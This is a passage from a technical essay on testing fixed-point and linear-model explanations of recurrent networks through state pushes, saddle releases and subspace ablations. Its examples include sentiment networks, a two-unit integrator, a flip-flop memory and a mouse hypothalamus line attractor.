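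The paper does not explain why one error is eleven times the other. Scale may account for part of the gap. In the results plots, the axis for the value being shifted runs from about −2 to 2, while the axis for the new pulse runs only from −1 to 1. If errors grow in proportion to the values, doubling the range quadruples the squared error, which would still leave a factor of nearly three. Timing may also contribute. The full network handled the pulse itself, so when the linear models took over, the new value may have been almost in place while the old value still had most of its shift to make. Reading out both values at the moment of the switch would show whether this was the case.

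The experiment tested only how the network relaxes after an input. It did not involve K, so it does not show whether the linear model predicts the response to the pulse itself.

### The effect of a single word

The explanation of the sentiment networks relies heavily on K. The slowest mode has λ close to 1, so the factor λᵏ makes little difference, and ℓ·Kx predicts the lasting effect of a word x wherever it appears in the review.

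When Maheswaranathan and colleagues averaged this number over 100 words of each kind, its sign agreed with the word-counting classifier's labels all along the line attractor. This agreement shows that the prediction is plausible, but not that it is correct for the LSTM. Testing that would require inserting the word into real reviews, preferably at several positions and after different preceding words, and measuring how far the network's output moves.

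### Shuffling the words

If each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of its position, shuffling a review should change almost nothing. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) tested this in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* by giving shuffled reviews to networks trained on ordinary ones. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU (a gated network somewhat simpler than an LSTM), fell by about 4 points. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, while the network without gates did not depend on word order.

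The four-point drop from shuffling probably overstates how much word order contributes to accuracy. On unshuffled Yelp reviews, the GRU scored 95.84 percent and a word-counting model scored 93.57 percent, a difference of 2.3 points. Shuffling removes information, but it also puts "not" in front of words it never applied to, and the network responds to the false negation. Even so, the additive account predicted almost no loss. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had suspected in 2019 that they were missing some mechanism for phrases such as "not bad", because gated networks did better than word-counting models.

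No additive account can handle negation, because "not" would have to contribute different amounts in different phrases. If "good" contributes +1 and "bad" contributes −1, then "not" must contribute −2 for "not good" to total −1, but +2 for "not bad" to total +1.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU on an artificial language to see how a network gets around this. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, one special word doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. The network still kept its running total on a line attractor. The special words moved the state away from the line, to places where the input Jacobian was different, and the state stayed off the line until the word's effect ended.

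The prediction improves when K is computed at h_mod, the displaced state that the network reaches after the modifying word, instead of at a fixed point on the line, as in the failed prediction. The predicted immediate effect of the next word x is then w·K(h_mod) x, where w is the vector of readout weights. In the artificial language, this matched the actual effect very well. The prediction is still linear in the input but is no longer linear in the state.

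For a GRU trained on real reviews, they calculated how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes K. The largest changes came after words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero" and "worst". The state returned to the line over the next five to ten words. Three correction terms, each a fixed matrix multiplied by the state's displacement along one direction, reproduced 98 percent of the variation in K. Two later checks of this account, removing those directions and adding similar terms to a word-counting model, are discussed with ablations and reduced networks.

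An average one-step error can easily hide a failure of this kind, because most words in a review are not modifiers and the displacements that modifiers cause lie outside the two directions in which the GRU's state varies most. It is therefore better to measure the error separately for each type of input, including those where the explanation is most likely to fail, which here means the words that follow a negation.

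In the same GRU, a word's effect on the output is large at first and takes about 50 steps to settle to its lasting value, so the last words of a review should count for more than they would earlier on. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review gives these effects time to settle and should remove the extra weight. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this, accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points on the test set (about 20 reviews) and 0.2 percentage points on the training set (about 1,000 reviews). The drop is in the predicted direction, but a net change of 20 test classifications is weak evidence without knowing how many changed each way.

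### Fixed points that noise displaces

A new condition can serve the same purpose as a new input. Researchers often add random noise to a network during training to make it more robust. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) found that many networks trained this way do best at a noise level close to the one used in training, even though one would expect them to do best without noise. They attribute this to a shift of the fixed points.

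Each unit in these networks sums its inputs and sets negative sums to zero. When the sum is near zero, noise added before this step raises the average output, because the unit cuts off downward fluctuations but passes upward ones. For a sum of exactly zero and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π) instead of zero, or about 0.04 at the training noise of 0.1. These shifts across units move the network's average state, which Eckstein and Srinivasan treat as the fixed point of the noisy network.

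They tested this on networks of 100 units that receive a constant number x and have to output a function of it, such as sin x. For each x, they calculated the fixed point with and without the effect of noise, and passed the difference through the output weights. The result closely matched the network's systematic error when run without noise, across the whole range of x. The calculation therefore predicts the error at zero noise, which implies that the network should perform best with some noise, but it does not directly give the best noise level.

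A linear model at the noiseless fixed point would not have predicted the effect, because noise with a mean of zero still has a mean of zero after passing through a linear rule. Once the average extra drive b is known, the linear model predicts how much the recurrent connections amplify it. The shift in the fixed point, δ, satisfies δ = Jδ + b, so the shift along each mode is (ℓ·b)/(1 − λ), which is 100 times ℓ·b when λ = 0.99.

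Eckstein and Srinivasan intervened on the noise, not on the fixed points. They varied the noise level at test time and also trained networks with noise that enters after the cut-off. Those networks did best with no noise. They found the preference in networks that navigate a maze, perform a set of cognitive tasks or track position, but checked the fixed-point prediction only in the networks that compute a function. A more direct test would be to run a network without noise and add to each unit the constant that noise would have added on average. If the shift causes the error, the error should largely disappear.

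### A fixed point that moves at every step

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* measures how closely the state of the Continuous Thought Machine trails its moving fixed point. Over 128 images, the state's mean distance is 41.4 from the current fixed point, 5.9 from the previous one, and 40.7 from the one before that.

Most of this contrast follows from how strongly the fixed points attract. In one step, a distance of 41.4 shrinks to 4.6 at the measured factor of 0.11, or to 5.8 at the predicted factor of 0.14, and by then the fixed point has moved. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* therefore calls the lag "largely structural". The attraction does not explain how far the fixed point moves at each step (a median of 37), which needs a separate explanation.

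The linear model also led to a prediction that failed. In suitable coordinates, the recurrent Jacobian is almost entirely a chain, in which activity passes from one pattern to the next without returning. Such a chain might explain the waves of activity that travel across the network's 4,096 units. If so, units early in the chain should peak before units late in the chain. However, the correlation between position in the chain and time of peak was −0.08, which is close to zero. The Jacobian changes at every step, so no single chain lasts long enough to determine the order of activity over a whole run. A linear model can therefore predict the next step well but fail to predict the pattern over fifty steps.

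These are all observations, but *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* also reports interventions, mostly on the query, the signal that determines which parts of the image the network attends to next. In these experiments, the unaltered network classified about 72 to 73 percent of the images correctly.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the query at its first value | Accuracy falls to 48 percent, but 97 percent of the fixed point's motion remains |
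| Use another image's query at every step | Accuracy falls to 67.5 percent |
| Hold the state still after the fourth step while the memory goes on accumulating it | Final accuracy falls to 28 percent |
| Feed the same states to the memory in random order | Final accuracy stays at 72 percent |

The last result is the opposite of the result for shuffled reviews. This network reads its answer from a memory that averages products of unit activities over time, so an additive account of the memory correctly predicts that order does not matter.

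### Forecasts that fail under intervention

Changes in the query also help predict the next attention map, but they cause little of the fixed point's motion. Adding the average change across images to the current query forecasts the next attention map with a cosine similarity of 0.996 on 400 held-out images, compared with 0.948 for a baseline that assumes no change. The fixed point moves just as regularly, but *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* points out that almost all of its motion remains when the query is frozen.

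A model of the state itself can be equally misleading. Take the two-unit integrator, in which unit 1 adds unit 2's value to its own at each step, and suppose that all ordinary inputs go to unit 1. Unit 2 then stays at zero, and every visited state has the form (c, 0). A regression on these runs learns that unit 1 keeps its value and adds its input. It learns nothing about the effect of unit 2, which never varied, and the usual convention of choosing the smallest matrix that fits sets that effect to zero. The fitted model is

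A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

whereas the true matrix is

J = [[1, 1], [0, 0.5]]

Both models exactly predict the response to new inputs to unit 1, at one step and in free running over any number of steps. No amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. But if someone sets unit 2 to 1, the fitted model predicts no change in the output, while the real network's output rises to 2.

The Jacobian gets this case right because it contains the derivative in every direction, including those in which the state never moves during ordinary runs. This is the main reason to prefer it to a regression that forecasts ordinary runs better. However, the Jacobian is accurate only for small displacements, and how small depends on the network. A researcher can find the limit by displacing the state by different amounts and running the network from each displaced state.

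## Pushing the state along eigenvectors

Pushing the state means displacing it at a chosen time, then letting the network run without further intervention. This tests the linear model in directions and at distances that ordinary inputs may never reach.

### The procedure

1. Choose a time at which the explanation makes a clear prediction, such as a pause between inputs, and save the state h at that time.
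2. Choose a direction, a sign and a size. Together they define the push d.
3. Run two copies of the network, one from h and one from h + d, with the same inputs and the same random noise.
4. After each step, subtract the unpushed state from the pushed one. The linear model predicts that the difference after k steps is Jᵏd, which equals the sum over the modes of λᵏ(ℓ·d) r. Compare the outputs in the same way.
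5. Double the size and repeat until the difference departs from the prediction by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand. Report the size at which this happens.

The two copies need the same noise because a persistent mode accumulates any difference between them. If independent noise changed each copy's stored value by a typical amount σ at each step, the copies would be about 14σ apart after a hundred steps even without a push.

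Pushing the state along both d and −d is worthwhile because the linear model predicts equal and opposite responses. If the measured responses don't add up to zero, the remainder comes from nonlinearity.

### Two pushes on the integrator

As the left eigenvector (1, 2) predicts, a push of (0, 1) on the two-unit integrator ends at (2, 0), while a push of (2, −1) has no lasting effect. Splitting the first push into modes shows how its effect develops:

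(0, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (2, −1)

The first part stays constant and the second halves at every step, so after k steps the state is (2 − 2 × 0.5ᵏ, 0.5ᵏ). The two parts initially cancel in unit 1, so the output appears only as the second part shrinks.

The next table compares four pushes of the same length.

| Push of length 1 | Immediate change in output | Lasting change in output |
|---|---|---|
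| (1, 0), along the line | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), at right angles to the line | 0 | 2 |
| (0.45, 0.89), along the left eigenvector | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| (0.89, −0.45), along the fast mode | 0.89 | 0 |

Pushing the state along the right eigenvector of the persistent mode excites only that mode, so it tests the mode's eigenvalue without interference from other modes. Pushing along the left eigenvector has the largest lasting effect for the size of the push, so it tests whether the explanation has identified what the network is most sensitive to.

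Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* that immediate and lasting effects can also differ in trained networks. They trained networks on five tasks, starting from either small or large output weights. The main activity lay largely along the output weights in networks where these were small, but almost at right angles to them where they were large, an arrangement they call oblique.

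In a task that required a steady rotation, Schuessler and colleagues pushed the state once, either along the output weights or along the direction in which activity varied most, and compared the result with an unpushed copy. In the oblique network, a push along the output weights moved the output to about 80, far from its usual sine wave, but the output later returned to the same wave as in the unpushed copy. A push of the same size along the main direction of activity permanently shifted the timing of the wave. In the network with small output weights, pushes in both directions had lasting effects.

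They repeated this with pushes of many sizes and at different times, excluding the first five time units after each push from the error. Across all five tasks, oblique networks were much less sensitive to pushes along the output weights than to pushes along the main activity. The output weights are therefore a poor guide to which pushes will last. This problem is probably common, since according to Schuessler and colleagues, the default settings of standard software give large output weights. The experiment does not test a particular fixed-point explanation, because the pushes were not along eigenvectors.

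### Finding the size at which the prediction fails

The two-unit integrator is exactly linear, so the linear predictions hold for pushes of any size. Suppose instead that the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 saturates, so that unit 1 adds tanh(h₂) at each step. This function is close to h₂ for small values but never exceeds 1. The fixed points and their Jacobians are the same as before, so a fixed-point analysis cannot distinguish this network from the linear one, but large pushes can.

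| Push | Predicted lasting output | Actual lasting output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.494 | 1% |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.956 | 4% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1.718 | 14% |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2.682 | 33% |

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the prediction holds up to a push of about 0.8. Whether that range is wide enough depends on how far ordinary inputs displace the state. If they move unit 2 by 0.1, the linear model is accurate well beyond what the task requires, but if they move it by 3, the model fails on every trial.

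Only changing the size of the push reveals this failure. Reversing its sign would not reveal it, because tanh is an odd function, so the responses to (0, 2) and (0, −2) are exactly opposite.

Saturation affects unstable modes more, since these grow without limit in the linear model. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes how activity in trained networks with tanh units settles at a fixed value or into a steady oscillation. A push along an unstable mode can therefore test the growth rate only before the units saturate.

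### Releasing the state beside a saddle

At a saddle, the linear model predicts how quickly the state will leave and which attractor it will reach. In the two-variable example from Sussillo and Barak, the matrix of derivatives at the saddle is [[0, 1], [0.5, −1]], and its positive eigenvalue is λ = 0.366. For a right eigenvector (1, b), the first row of the matrix gives b = λ, so the unstable direction is (1, 0.366). For a left eigenvector ℓ = (1, d), the first column gives 0.5d = λ, so ℓ = (1, 0.732).

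Near the saddle, the sign of h₁ + 0.732h₂ therefore predicts which attractor the state will reach: (1, ½) if the sum is positive and (−1, −½) if it is negative. For example, the sum at (0.12, −0.2) is 0.12 − 0.146 = −0.026, and a state released there does go to (−1, −½), even though it starts slightly nearer to (1, ½).

A displacement along the unstable mode grows as e^(0.366t), so it triples in ln 3 / 0.366 = 3.0 time units. Each halving of the starting distance from the boundary should delay the state's departure by another ln 2 / 0.366 = 1.9 time units. This delay is a good quantitative test because it depends on the eigenvalue, not only on the existence of a boundary.

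The linear model's prediction of which attractor the state reaches also fails for large enough perturbations. The model predicts that states released at multiples of (0.7, −1) all go to (−1, −½), because 0.7 − 0.732 is negative. This holds up to a multiple of about 0.53. States released at larger multiples go to the other attractor, because the true boundary between the attractors bends away from the linear model's straight line. At h₂ = −1, the linear model places the boundary at h₁ = 0.73, but it is at about 0.63.

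### Graded pulses in the flip-flop network

Sussillo and Barak carried out similar tests on their three-bit memory, a network of 1,000 units. They searched from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and two had four unstable modes each. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable mode. The eight memories correspond to the corners of a cube, whose 12 edges join memories that differ by one bit, so some of these pairs had more than one saddle between them.

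Sussillo and Barak released the network's state just off each saddle along its unstable mode, and the state moved to the attractors on either side. They also released it near the two fixed points with four unstable modes. These two points appeared to connect three memories, but they could see no use for them in the task. Training may simply have produced these points by accident.

Releasing the state beside a saddle shows where it can go, but not whether an ordinary input sends it that way. To test this, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, where the first bit flips from −1 to 1, and varied the height of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back. Beyond some height, it crossed over and settled at the new memory.

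This is good evidence that the saddle lies on the boundary between those two memories. It is weaker evidence about how the network responds to a normal pulse, which has a height of 1 and may move the state across the boundary far from the saddle. In that case, the response depends on where the boundary is, and the slow motion near the saddle matters only for pulses that never occur in the task.

The experiment would be stricter if the researcher used the linear model to predict the pulse height at which the network switches. The researcher would record the state h at the end of each pulse and calculate ℓ·(h − h*), where h* is the saddle and ℓ is the left eigenvector of its unstable mode. The network should switch at the pulse height where this number changes sign. If it switches at a clearly different height, either the pulse ends too far from the saddle for the linear model to apply or another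 saddle controls the transition.

### Counting where releases end

Maheswaranathan and colleagues automated such releases in their survey of trained networks. In each three-bit memory network, they started the state a small distance from a fixed point, ran the network and recorded which fixed point it reached. They did this 100 times per fixed point and turned the results into a graph whose arrows give the probability of moving from one fixed point to another.

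When the full network's state was pushed away from a stable point and released, it always returned to that point. From every unstable point, the state could leave along at least two paths, which led to nearby stable points. These results confirmed the earlier classification of the points as stable or unstable, which was based on their eigenvalues.

The linear model also predicts how releases near a saddle with one unstable mode will divide between the two exits. A small random displacement is equally likely to fall on either side, so each exit should receive about half of the releases. With 100 releases, chance produces deviations of around 5 percentage points. A split of 80 to 20 would mean that the releases started too far out or that the displacements were not random. The sign of ℓ·d also predicts which exit each release will take, so 100 releases provide 100 tests. If the eigenvector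 were uninformative, about 50 of these predictions would be correct by chance.

These graphs don't show how the state moves or whether it ever comes near the starting point during the task. The two apparently useless fixed points in Sussillo and Barak's network would appear in such a graph with arrows that look like any others.

### Pushes that cross a boundary

A push from an attractor must be large to change where the state settles, but the linear model at the attractor predicts that the state always returns. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, therefore looked for the boundary between basins of attraction. They trained a separate neural network to compute a number ψ from the state that grows exponentially at a fixed rate as the state moves. ψ is zero on the boundary, where states never reach an attractor. In the two-variable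 example, h₁ + 0.732h₂ approximates such a function only near the saddle.

Once ψ is known, an optimiser can find the nearest point where ψ is zero, which gives the shortest push that crosses the boundary. This push generally does not point at the other attractor. In a three-unit network with a two-bit memory, Dabholkar and Barak found that a push guided by ψ switched the memory, while a push of equal size aimed straight at the desired attractor did not.

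They also tested a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They drew random curves between its two attractors and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find where the outcome changed. The zeros of ψ closely matched these crossing points, and the push guided by ψ was again the shortest. However, they have no mathematical guarantee that a good approximation to ψ puts the boundary in the right place, so it is still necessary to run the network from both sides of the predicted boundary.

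In the two-variable example, choosing the best direction shortens the push only slightly. A push from (−1, −½) straight toward the other attractor must be longer than 1.118 to cross the boundary, while the shortest push that reaches the boundary has a length of about 1.102. This shortest push points almost exactly along (1, 0.732), the left eigenvector at the saddle.

A simpler method is enough for a single direction. The researcher finds one push size that switches the outcome and one that does not, tries the size halfway between them, and repeats this on the half where the outcome changes. Ten runs narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

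Some boundaries have no fixed point on them. Dabholkar and Barak constructed a system with two stable loops, of radius 1 and 3, separated by an unstable loop of radius 2. A push must exceed a sharp threshold to move the state from one stable loop to the other, but searching for fixed points does not reveal what sets that threshold.

### When the eigenvectors are a poor guide

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the explanation, because several properties of eigenvectors can make a push misleading. Each of them leaves recognisable signs.

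Complex eigenvalues are the easiest to recognise. Their eigenvectors are also complex, but the network's state is real, so the researcher has to push it within the plane spanned by the eigenvector's real and imaginary parts. The displacement rotates in that plane as it grows or decays, so its sign has no fixed meaning. In the sine-wave generator, the displacement should point the opposite way after half a turn, which takes about 31 time units at the slowest frequency and 5 at the fastest. A researcher who checked only at that moment might conclude that the push had the wrong sign.

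When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual modes may not be meaningful. Both attractors in the two-variable example are an extreme case. Their matrix is [[−1, 0], [0.5, −1]], which has the eigenvalue −1 twice but only one right eigenvector, (0, 1), and one left eigenvector, (1, 0). The dot product of these eigenvectors is zero, so no scaling can make it 1, and the usual sum over modes does not exist. A push of (0.1, 0) raises the other variable to a peak of 0.018 after one time unit, and then both decay.

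If the lower −1 becomes −1.01, the sum over modes exists again but is no more useful. The push (1, 0) then equals (1, 50) minus 50 times (0, 1). These two large terms nearly cancel, so a small error in either eigenvector would make the prediction badly wrong. A sign of this problem is that the left and right eigenvectors of the same mode are almost perpendicular. In that case, it is better to calculate Jᵏd directly and treat the nearly equal modes as a group.

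Pushing a gated network trained on the context task along its single slowest eigenvector tests only part of the mechanism, because these networks integrate with many slow modes. To find out how many modes a network needed, Maheswaranathan and colleagues deleted them from the linear model one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and recalculated the response to one unit of relevant input.

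Displacements can also grow for a while even if every mode decays. Suppose unit 1 of the integrator keeps 90 percent of its value at each step instead of all of it. After a push of (0, 1), its value rises from 0 to 1, 1.4 and 1.51, then falls to 1.48 and 1.40 and eventually returns to zero. A researcher who stopped after three steps would see only the growth, even though the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. Running the network for several time constants of the slowest mode avoids this mistake. Because of this growth, a push can also start inside the region where the linear model holds and leave it later, so the largest displacement along the way matters as much as the initial one.

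### Controls of the wrong size

If the control push differs in size from the test push, the comparison can show a false difference between directions or hide a real one. This can easily happen because software usually returns right eigenvectors with a length of 1, while the scaling ℓ·r = 1 gives the integrator's left eigenvector a length of 2.24. Adding each eigenvector to the state without rescaling it makes the push along the left eigenvector 2.24 times as large.

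In the integrator with the saturating connection, for example, a push of (0, 2) has a lasting effect of 2.68 on the output. The linear prediction for a push along (2, −1) is no lasting effect, but a control push of (4, −2) leaves the output at 1.32, about half the effect of the original push. This control is more than twice as long as the original push, and the linear prediction fails at that size. A control as long as the original push, (1.79, −0.89), leaves the output at only 0.21.

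Random directions are a convenient control but an undemanding one. In a network of 1,000 units, a random push typically has only about 3 percent of the lasting effect of an equal push along the left eigenvector, so almost any direction related to the task would do better. A more demanding control starts from a direction v in which the state varies a lot during the task, and removes the part that should matter:

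v − (ℓ·v / ℓ·ℓ) ℓ

The result is scaled to the same length as the real push. It lies in a direction that the network uses, but it should have no lasting effect on the persistent mode.

### Pushes outside the visited states

Training shapes a network's behaviour only around the states it visits during training. If a push moves the state elsewhere, it may reach attractors or boundaries that play no part in the task. The response is real, but it shows how the network behaves under conditions that never occur during the task.

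In a standard GRU, a unit that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range, so a push that sets a unit to 1.3 creates a state that no sequence of inputs could produce. Other problematic states are harder to identify because each unit has an ordinary value and only the combination is unusual. One way to find them is to compare the distance from the pushed state to the nearest visited state with the distances between neighbouring visited states from different trials. If the pushed state is ten times farther away, the result needs a separate justification.

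A push can take its size from the network's own activity. Record two trials at the same time step, with states h and h′, and replace only the stored value in the first trial with the value from the second. On a straight line attractor, with ℓ·r = 1, the push is

d = (ℓ·(h′ − h)) r

The explanation predicts that the first trial will then produce the output for the second trial's stored value. The pushed state may still be one the network never visits, because the rest of its activity comes from the first trial, but the task does produce that change in the stored value.

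Pushing the state away from those the network visits on ordinary trials is sometimes justified. A saddle often lies off the ordinary path, and testing it requires pushing the state there. But if all the integrator's inputs go to unit 1, a push of (0, 1) reveals a connection that contributes nothing on ordinary trials. This push is evidence of what the network can do, and it would be wrong to report it as evidence of how the network does its task.

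### Comparing pushes with real inputs

Real inputs can displace the state in far fewer directions than a researcher can. Near a fixed point, an input x displaces the state by about Kx in one step, where K is the input Jacobian. The three-bit memory has three input channels, so its inputs can move the 1,000-dimensional state only within a three-dimensional subspace in a single step. About 5 percent of a random push's length lies in that subspace.

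Inputs do not always push the state in the directions that stand out in a plot of the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak plotted their eight memories in the three dimensions in which activity varied most, but the input pulses lay in other dimensions. A pulse therefore moves the state off the line between two memories, and the recurrent connections then bring it to the new memory. A push along that line skips the first step.

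Inputs can move the state in more directions over several steps than in one. Suppose the integrator receives its input only through unit 2. No single pulse can produce (2, −1), but two can. A pulse of 2 takes the state from the origin to (0, 2), which becomes (2, 1) at the next step, and a pulse of −2 then gives (2, −1). That push has no lasting effect because it produces the same state as two opposite pieces of evidence, whose contributions of 4 and −4 cancel.

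If the linear model of the input is correct, pushing the state by Kx should have the same effect as delivering the input x. In the sentiment networks, a researcher could compare the two effects for any word. After "not", they should differ if the input Jacobian K comes from a fixed point on the line attractor, because the negation has changed how the network responds to the next word. This difference would suggest that the input Jacobian is the faulty part of the explanation. If the effect of the state push matched Jᵏd, that would show that the recurrent part is sound.

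An input that stays on has a different effect from a brief push. *Manifold Transform by Recurrent Cortical Circuit Enhances Robust Encoding of Familiar Stimuli* (2024) derives the steady response to a small, constant change in the input. In continuous time, each decaying mode settles at the dot product of the input change and the mode's left eigenvector, times the mode's time constant, −1/λ. A slow mode can therefore dominate the response even if the input excites it only weakly.

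### Stimulating cells in the hypothalamus

Neuroscientists have carried out a similar experiment in living mice. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair et al., 2023) proposed that position along a line attractor in this brain region represents the intensity of a mouse's aggressive state. It based this on a model fitted to recordings, so the line could have reflected slow input from elsewhere in the brain.

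In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested a line attractor explanation by stimulating individual cells with light. They recorded neural activity in mice watching other mice fight and fitted a model with one slow and one faster dimension. After removing the other mice, they stimulated the five cells that contributed most to one of these dimensions, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

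| Cells stimulated | Response |
|---|---|
| Five cells of the slow dimension (8 mice) | Activity rose further with each pulse and decayed slowly, levelling off after the third |
| Five cells of the faster dimension (7 mice) | Activity rose during each pulse and returned to baseline |
| Randomly selected cells outside both dimensions | No activity along either dimension |

In another test, Vinograd and colleagues first moved the activity up the line and then stimulated cells of the faster dimension. The activity returned to its new position on the line rather than to the original baseline. This is stronger evidence than persistence alone, because it shows that more than one position on the line attracts activity from the side. The stimulated cells were about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight, so the pushes were realistic in size for those cells. Slow-dimension cells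 that the light had not targeted also accumulated the pulses, which suggests that connections between cells contribute to the memory.

The experiment differs from a push along an eigenvector in how the cells were chosen. Vinograd and colleagues chose the cells in which slow activity appeared most strongly, which corresponds more closely to the right eigenvector than to the left. In the two-unit integrator, the same rule would select unit 1, even though stimulating unit 2 has twice the lasting effect. In their control, stimulating the five cells of the faster dimension had little or no effect on the slow one. This reduces the concern but does not rule out other cells with a strong influence on the line.

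Neither kind of stimulation obviously changed the behaviour of the mice, whose heads were fixed in place. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this part of the brain holds a lasting value, but not the claim that this value controls the animal's behaviour.

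## Removing a direction or an attractor

Ablation removes activity that is already there, whereas a push adds activity that the network might never produce during the task. If a network stores its running total as a position on a line, removing the state's component along that line should erase the total and leave everything else working. Whether this is a fair test depends on how the researcher removes the component.

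### Four choices

The researcher can remove the state's component along the direction at one chosen step or after every step. Removing it after every step amounts to running a different network, because a projection follows each update. This blocks any signal that passes through the direction, even briefly.

The removed component also has to be replaced with some value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may put the state far from any the network normally visits. If the stored value normally ranges from 8 to 12, setting it to zero moves the state by about 10, while setting it to its mean of 10 moves the state by at most 2. However, using the mean barely changes trials whose values were already close to it. A value from another, randomly chosen trial stays within the normal range and still breaks the link between the stored value and the current trial.

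The third choice is the geometry. For a direction v of length 1, the usual projection at right angles replaces h with h − (v·h) v. To remove one mode and leave the others exactly as they were, the researcher subtracts (ℓ·h) r instead, which is the same as multiplying h by I − rℓᵀ. (Here h is measured from the fixed point, and ℓ·r = 1.)

Finally, the researcher can remove the direction to test whether the network needs it, or remove everything else to test whether the direction is enough on its own.

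### Four removals from the integrator

Suppose the two-unit integrator is in the state (0, 1). An input has just reached unit 2, and the output, unit 1, is still 0. If nothing interferes, the state moves to (2, 0).

| Removal | State after removal | Size of displacement | Output from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … 2 |
| Line direction (1, 0), once | (0, 1) | 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … 2 |
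| Line direction (1, 0), after every step | (0, 1) | 0, then 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … 0 |
| Persistent mode, with I − rℓᵀ, once | (−2, 1) | 2 | −2, −1, −0.5, … 0 |
| Left eigenvector's direction (1, 2), once | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.89 | −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, … 0 |

Removing the line direction once from the state (0, 1) changes nothing, because that state has no component along (1, 0). A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the line attractor plays no part in the memory. The evidence is still in unit 2 and reaches the line over the next few steps. Removing the line direction k steps later reduces the final output to 2 × 0.5ᵏ, which destroys half the memory after one step and seven-eighths after three.

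Removing a direction after every step avoids this mistake but can cause the opposite one. Removing unit 2's direction, (0, 1), after every step also abolishes the memory, although unit 2 only relays the input. Once the state has settled at (2, 0), removing (0, 1) leaves the memory intact, so varying when a direction is removed can help distinguish a unit that relays the input from one that stores it.

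The last two removals in the table both leave a state with ℓ·h = 0, so no memory remains. Subtracting the persistent mode leaves the fast mode unchanged, but the output jumps to −2 before it decays, so a researcher who measured it immediately would see a large error of the wrong kind. Removing the left eigenvector's direction erases the memory with the smallest possible displacement, but also removes four-fifths of the fast mode.

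The researcher could not have chosen which direction to remove using activity and eigenvalues alone. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) compares two linear networks that follow the same trajectory and have the same eigenvalues but differ in one connection. Disturbing one variable has a lasting effect on the other in only one of the networks. Deleting the integrator's connection from unit 2 to unit 1 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but ends unit 2's influence on the output.

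### Removing negation from a sentiment network

Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the sentiment network's state off the line attractor. To find out where these modifiers send it, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states that follow them and calculated their principal components, the directions in which these states vary most. They kept these directions at right angles to the line attractor. Two components accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance.

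If this account is right, removing the modifier directions should eliminate the effects of "not" and "extremely" without changing how the network adds up ordinary words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every step while the network read a short favourable review, a negated version and an emphatic version. The three outputs normally diverge. With the subspace removed, the differences between them collapsed, but the network still added up the ordinary words. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no such effect. Over the whole test set, removing the modifier subspace lowered accuracy by roughly 4 percentage points, about as much as shuffling the words, while removing the random subspace had almost no effect on accuracy.

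The survival of ordinary accumulation is informative, because removing a subspace at right angles to the integrator's line can still disrupt the memory. Removing unit 2's direction, which is also at right angles to the line, abolished the memory.

Shuffling the words in each review and removing the modifier subspace reduce accuracy by similar amounts, but they may cause errors on different reviews. The similar losses therefore don't show that the network uses word order only through this subspace. A researcher could test whether it does by applying both interventions together. If word order acts only through the subspace, shuffling should not reduce accuracy further after the subspace is removed.

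For the network trained on an artificial language, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed directions taken from the linear model. They linearized the network around the fixed point nearest to the state that each modifier produced, then removed that state's components along individual left eigenvectors. Removing one very fast mode destroyed the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing an oscillating pair of modes destroyed the effect of "not" on "bad" a few words later. They ranked the modes by how much damage each removal did, which could have favoured this result, but the same modes also had the left eigenvectors closest to the displacements that the two modifiers cause. The experiment is therefore a closer test of the fixed-point explanation than the one on real reviews, although the task is much simpler.

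### What a loss of 68 reviews can show

The network also starts each review from a learned initial state that lies far from the line attractor. This state has a sizeable component in the two-dimensional modifier plane and changes the effect of the first words much as "extremely" would. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed that component once, before the first word. Accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points (68 reviews) on the test set and by 0.23 points (1,150 reviews) on the training set. Removing the component in a random plane instead did not affect accuracy.

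The explanation predicts a small loss. Displacements in the modifier plane decay with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so only the opening of a review should lose its extra weight, and few classifications depend on the opening. The network originally misclassified about 1,660 of the 40,000 test reviews, so 68 more errors is an increase of about 4 percent.

Both figures are net changes. A removal with no systematic effect could turn some right verdicts wrong and some wrong ones right, and if it changed n verdicts at random, the net change would typically be about √n. A net loss of 68 is more than twice that size only if fewer than about 1,160 verdicts changed in total, which is plausible, but the total is unreported. For the training set, the same limit is about 330,000 of the 500,000 reviews, so chance is not a believable explanation there.

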